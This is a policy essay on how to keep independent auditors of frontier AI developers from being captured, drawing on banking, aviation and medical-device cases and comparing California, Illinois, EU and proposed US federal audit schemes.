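In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and reported that examiners, despite their legal powers, deferred too much to the banks and were slow to press their concerns. Many believed that avoiding confrontation would get them more of the information they needed from the banks. Inside the New York Fed, a habit of seeking consensus weakened criticisms before they reached a bank. One employee told Beim that within three weeks of starting the job, "I saw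 the capture set in".

Beim's evidence is mainly what employees said soon after a disaster, when people tend to notice faults they had tolerated. It covers one regulator and cannot show how much difference tougher examiners would have made. But the New York Fed commissioned the review and had no obvious reason to want such a harsh result.

Beim's examiners were polite because they thought they needed a bank's goodwill, even though they could compel it to hand over its records. That reason applies even more to METR, which has only goodwill to rely on. Working alongside Anthropic's staff every day may also lead METR's team to see problems the way those staff do. Rotating the six would help, as Tirole's argument about short relationships suggests, although each newcomer would need time to learn the systems. METR could also have colleagues who have never worked at Anthropic review each draft.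 American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they have overseen, and OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods too.

### Boeing's certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes delegation further than bank regulators do. It authorises some Boeing employees to certify on the agency's behalf that parts of an aircraft meet safety rules. These employees know the design far better than most government engineers could, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers.

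Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did this work. Of those surveyed, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey does not show how often the pressure changed a decision, or that it caused the crashes. Still, Boeing had no reason to exaggerate the problem, and employees who fear retaliation may understate it in a company survey.

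METR's staff are more independent of Anthropic than Boeing's certifiers were of Boeing, because no manager at Anthropic sets their pay. But they have less authority. A Boeing employee's finding could count legally as the FAA's, while METR cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model. The FAA could also take back the work it had delegated, whereas no American agency currently has comparable power to approve or reject frontier models.

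Embedded evaluators rely on safety researchers at AI companies for explanations and warnings. Of the people at these companies, those researchers most resemble Boeing's certifiers. Their employer can dismiss them, and they may know of a problem long before an evaluator does. After the crashes, Congress allowed the FAA to fine managers who interfere with certifiers. At OpenAI, an engineer who is not on the approved list cannot discuss a concern with Apollo in any depth until Apollo has told the company.

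## Laws and proposals for licensing, choosing and paying AI auditors

No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to let evaluators into their offices, so either company can end the arrangement. Legislators have begun to change this. California will register AI auditors and give some of them official status, but no developer has to hire one. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the European Union expects outside tests of many new models. A bill in Congress would license evaluators and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent danger. Most of these schemes have sensible rules about evaluators' financial interests but do much less to limit the developer's power to choose its evaluator, which largely determines q in the condition for honest reporting.

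### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed design so far for auditing AI companies. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom, which could gain work or influence if governments adopted it. (Not every author endorses every part.)

One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge one particular system. The proposal describes this as the best of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. Level 2 is its near-term goal for the leading developers. The auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.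 At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

Patients with PIP's breast implants would have learned from such a label that TÜV's auditors had largely trusted the company's records. But a company could buy a level 1 audit and advertise that it had passed without mentioning the level.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the models a company uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how its managers make safety decisions. They also want auditors to list the assumptions behind their conclusions. A conclusion would lapse automatically once one of its assumptions stopped being true, for example because the developer had changed the model. Hospital accreditation, by contrast, lasts three years whatever happens in the meantime.

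On independence, they call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for cooling-off periods in both directions between auditors and developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent exploration of ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but they don't recommend a particular one.

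They propose an overseer modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit, the government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Until it exists, they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent checks on the quality of audits. This would be better than no checks, but a company paying voluntarily could stop when it disliked the results, whereas companies cannot opt out of the PCAOB's levy.

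Where the law doesn't require audits, developers need another reason to accept them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, particularly for health and defence. They also want governments to decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require AI companies that sell to government to have explicit cover for those risks. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has a strong reason to want an honest audit.

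### A fund paid for by developers

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, focus on payment. They suggest that each leading developer pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, to which philanthropists could also contribute. The companies' annual capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. If five companies each paid $10 million, the fund would receive $50 million a year from them, less than METR alone raised in six months of 2026.

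The fund, not the developer, would select and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society. Assessors would need good security and a record of finding faults in AI systems, and they would have to stop assessing a company after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and a company that retaliated would face sanctions.

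This would bring q close to zero, as random assignment did in Gujarat, because no single developer could take away an assessor's work. The fund would still depend on developers as a group. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, to provide the first money, and the plan doesn't oblige any company to keep contributing. If several large developers thought the assessors were too harsh, they could jointly threaten to stop contributing. Developers would also still control access to their models. The plan requires that assessors have enough access, but the fund would have no legal power to make a company hand over an unreleased model.

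Koivula and Tlaie draw on the response to a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV. The example is awkward because TÜV Rheinland later certified PIP's implants, but the incentives differed. The entrepreneurs stood to lose their own property if a boiler exploded, and their association had to pay for the damage it insured. By contrast, when PIP's implants ruptured, the victims were patients, who had no say in choosing the inspector. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would also fall on outsiders, so Koivula and Tlaie want liability laws that make developers pay for such harm, and lower insurance premiums for developers that accept credible assessments.

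### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. One of them, AB 1405, regulates auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the law and its earlier versions, which show how the independence rules changed.

From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" AI audit in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an audit of whether they do would probably be covered, though testing what a model knows about biology, as SecureBio does, probably would not be.

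Registration is much easier than accreditation. An auditor has to supply its contact details, certifications, the laws it audits under, a description of its services and its operating procedures. The agency does not have to assess the auditor's competence, and it must tell the public that registration is not an endorsement.

The law's independence rules are stronger. An auditor may not take on a client if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. Accenture, which sells services based on Claude, might struggle to meet this test as Anthropic's auditor. Auditors may not judge a system they helped to design or run, which would exclude a company in Goodfire's position at OpenAI. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the matters under audit. A reasonable fee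 from the client does not count as a conflict.

The rule on future jobs became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client until 12 months after the audit. The final law bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while working on the audit, so they can apply the day after it ends. This gap is significant because the hope of a future job helped cause the KPMG leak.

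Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of the law's independence rules. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the state's accountancy board, which investigates. The exemption spares accountants from following two sets of rules, but it leaves the large accounting firms under standards written for a different kind of audit.

An auditor must give its client a report that lists any deficiencies and any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. The client does not have to publish the report. An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration after a chance to correct the violation, and the agency can refer the case to the state's attorney general.

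### California's official verifiers

The other law, SB 813, creates a category of auditor with official status, the independent verification organization (IVO). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs people with enough expertise and is free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge the company market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result.

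The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know things that state officials do not, but they will also help set the standards for the people who judge their employers, which is the kind of influence Stigler warned about. Competition between the companies may limit this, although all of them could benefit from lenient criteria.

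Each IVO has to report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding, but not on what it found at any particular developer.

In an early version of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. A later version, described in a California Assembly analysis, dropped this but would have set up a commission and let auditors assess models against an "advanced safety standard". The final law has no commission.

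It is probably good that the final law dropped the presumption. A certificate that protected developers from lawsuits would have been worth a great deal of money, so they would have had a strong reason to look for the evaluator most likely to grant one. Under that law, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant in a lawsuit over harm from AI but does not settle it. A developer could use the audit to argue that it had been careful, but a victim's lawyer could point to a warning in it that the developer had ignored, so some companies may decide they are safer without one.

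SB 813 states that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and AB 1405 does not require an audit either. Unless another law requires audits, California will have restricted who can carry them out without creating a new duty to buy one.

### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit is useful for checking a company's habits and procedures but less suited to checking particular models, because a developer can release several between audits.

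The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) deals with models directly. Its safety and security chapter makes outside evaluation the rule for models that pose serious risks, with two exceptions. This is a little stricter than Koivula and Tlaie suggest when they describe the code as setting out the situations in which companies need an independent assessment.

The first exception is for a model that is at least about as safe as one already assessed. The developer makes this comparison itself, at least initially, so it can avoid an outside test by judging its own model favourably. The other exception is for a developer that has searched early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code suggests searching through a public call lasting 20 business days. A developer that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's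 risks are acceptable.

The developer chooses the evaluator and sends any report to the EU's AI Office. If it used no outside evaluator, it has to explain why. The code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it still have to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a developer does not need a certificate before releasing a model, whereas a manufacturer of breast implants needs one from a notified body before selling them.

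### The FRONTIER Act

The most complete American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. As introduced, the bill divides developers into three tiers. The dollar amounts it uses cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | None, but it must report on any outside testing it used |
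| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | The annual audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The annual audit takes the company's framework as given, while the IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

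This test relies heavily on judgment. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring benefits worth $200 billion and sees a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. If the IVO puts the chance at 3 per cent, the expected loss is $300 billion and the model fails. Nobody can reliably distinguish a 1 per cent chance of such a disaster from a 3 per cent chance. An IVO that wanted to please a developer could therefore choose the lower figure without saying anything provably false, and a second evaluator could only offer another opinion.

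### Licences and lawsuits

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. Applicants would have to explain their methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest, and IVOs would have to report their funding sources. For the annual audits, the bill itself bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and from making the fee depend on the result.

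The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified did not meet the standard. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the models fell short because the developer did not carry out that remedy. An IVO could also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

A licensed IVO would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The practical reason for this immunity is that few organisations would accept the work if one mistake could make them liable for a disaster costing billions. But apart from damage to the IVO's reputation, the main remaining penalty is losing the licence.

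That penalty depends on how many clients the IVO has. Suppose each client is worth the same amount, V, and an adverse report adds a 50 per cent chance of losing the client. With three clients, losing the licence costs the IVO 3V, so it does better financially by reporting honestly if the chance of exposure is at least 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 17 per cent. With one client, that chance has to be at least 50 per cent. Very few companies are big enough to be in the top tier, so an IVO with a single large client is quite likely.

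### Access, reports and emergency orders

A very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO would report any important limit on its access. These access rights are stronger than any METR has at Anthropic, because the developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing.

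The IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not keep bad news from the government by arguing over a draft. If the IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to submit a new report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, though the bill does not say how many of these back-checks there should be.

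Within 30 days of receiving a report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with reasons for the redactions. Federal and state officials could ask the Under Secretary to decide whether a redaction went too far, and the Under Secretary could read the full report before deciding. If Anthropic had been required to publish METR's November report under these rules, a public official could have checked whether the redactions protected security or only the company's commercial interests.

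If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

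The bill does not require an IVO to assess a new model before release. A developer could launch one between the six-monthly reports, and the IVO might find a problem only after millions of people had started using it.

### A bill under revision

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, a second committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won large majorities in both houses in the November elections.

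Trahan is now revising the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. METR studied this subject at Anthropic.

The biggest change is that stricter state laws would survive, according to an outline Trahan published on 19 November. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as auditing, and Trahan's office named Illinois's SB 315 as one of the laws it targeted. The full text of the new version had not appeared by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January,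 its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The schemes compared

The table covers the two proposals, California's two laws, the EU code and the July version of the FRONTIER Act as it applies to very large developers.

| Scheme | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Publication | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Standard terms would limit shopping | Alternatives to the developer still to be explored | Deeper at higher assurance levels | Summary or redacted report | Auditor can lose accreditation |
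| Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | The fund, mainly with developers' money | "Sufficient", in secure settings | Left to future standards | For companies that retaliate |
| AB 1405 | Developer | Developer | No legal right, but auditor must report gaps | Report goes to the developer | Auditor can lose registration |
| SB 813 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | No legal right | IVO reports yearly on methods and funding | IVO can lose designation |
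| EU code | Developer | No fixed rule | Enough for thorough testing, normally over 20 business days | Reports go to the AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer, under rules still to be written | Legal right to unredacted material | Redacted report, with official review of redactions | Developer fined, IVO can lose licence |

None of these schemes lets an evaluator stop a release, but two connect evaluators with a public authority that could. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, and under the bill the Commerce Secretary could suspend one. California's agency has no such power under either of the state's new laws, so an auditor there can only tell its client about a problem.

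Only Koivula and Tlaie's fund takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. This is surprising, because the risk of capture is well known and several of the laws borrow other safeguards from financial auditing. One explanation is that legislators copied Sarbanes-Oxley, which also left companies to choose their auditors. Developers would also resist giving their secrets to an evaluator they had not picked.

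### Too few auditors

The most practical objection to compulsory audits is that hardly anyone can carry them out. If every large developer needed an auditor next year, some would hire people who knew little about frontier models, and those auditors' reports might reassure the public without good reason.

Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) within a year of the Under Secretary licensing the first one able to take on a client. An IVO could subcontract specialised work, such as tests of biological risk, but would remain responsible for the result. Congress's audit office would review the market every year, including how many IVOs there were, what kept others from entering and whether they were independent of the industry.

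These are good provisions, but one IVO would be enough to start the time limit for every developer. A shortage of IVOs would at least give them more bargaining power, as it may have for Europe's notified bodies. The EU's exception for developers who cannot find an evaluator is riskier, because a developer that would rather avoid an outside test has little reason to search hard.

Registration could also reduce the supply of auditors. California officials estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of the scheme. If 40 auditors registered and their fees covered the full estimate, each would pay $125,000 to $250,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small non-profit might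 leave the market. The fee would be much lower if hundreds of auditors registered, which is possible because the law covers every kind of AI audit relevant under state law.

### Protection for large companies

Stigler's theory also suggests a danger that large developers will welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, argues that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his view that some of these businesses might withdraw from certain states.

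This point is fair for AI laws in general, but it is weaker against compulsory audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would require an audit only once a company had spent $1 billion on AI development in three years, and an IVO only once it had spent $10 billion. Few start-ups spend close to either amount.

The thresholds may exclude too much. The Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a company might build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion and escape the audit. The rule helps small developers by allowing them to pose more risk, which is the opposite of what Stigler's theory predicts.

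### Different rules in different states

The technology industry would prefer one national standard. The CCIA, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast people would adopt AI.

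If audit rules differ, a developer might need separate reports for Illinois, Washington and the EU, each with its own definitions, and the few qualified evaluators could spend their time repeating work. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring California's agency to accept, where practicable, reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Other governments could do the same at little cost.

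The industry's case for overriding stricter state laws is weaker. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to block state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". State laws would also be a useful safeguard if the federal licensing office became too lenient. If Illinois could still demand its own audit, a developer would have to satisfy two authorities and would gain less by capturing one.

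### Competition among verifiers

Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing IVOs. It argues that competition will lead them to improve their methods, and that the government can revoke the licence of any whose work proves unsound. Fathom also promoted California's law, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

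Fathom is right that a test written into law would quickly go out of date. But developers choose among competing IVOs, and a developer may prefer a lenient assessment to a rigorous one. Corporate bond ratings appear to have become less informative as a third rating agency gained market share, and some of Europe's notified bodies, which certify medical devices, offered to review a fictitious hip implant leniently. The FRONTIER Act does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report, although the department's rules could.

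Revoking licences is a reasonable answer only if the government finds out which IVOs are too lenient before a catastrophe reveals it. This makes the Under Secretary's power to have findings reproduced more important than it looks, and the power would be much more useful if the bill required a minimum number of random checks. Without those checks, competition could easily reward IVOs for seldom causing trouble for the firms they assess.

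### The case for government review

Some people think governments should decide for themselves whether a dangerous model can be sold. According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the authority to stop the release of catastrophically risky models. A government can demand access, does not rely on the developer for business and can act on what it finds.

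The FRONTIER Act's emergency power gives some protection, but it is narrow because the danger must be imminent and the Secretary has to prove it. Requiring approval before release would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the law does for new drugs. This would protect much better against a model whose dangers nobody understood yet. It would also delay every model, including the safe ones, and an agency short of experts might delay them for a long time. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the skills or speed for the job.

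Developers could also try to capture the government. The Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses IVOs and would have the final say on emergency orders. Under the bill, these orders would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary were too close to the industry, a developer could keep running a dangerous model even after an IVO had referred it within the required 72 hours.
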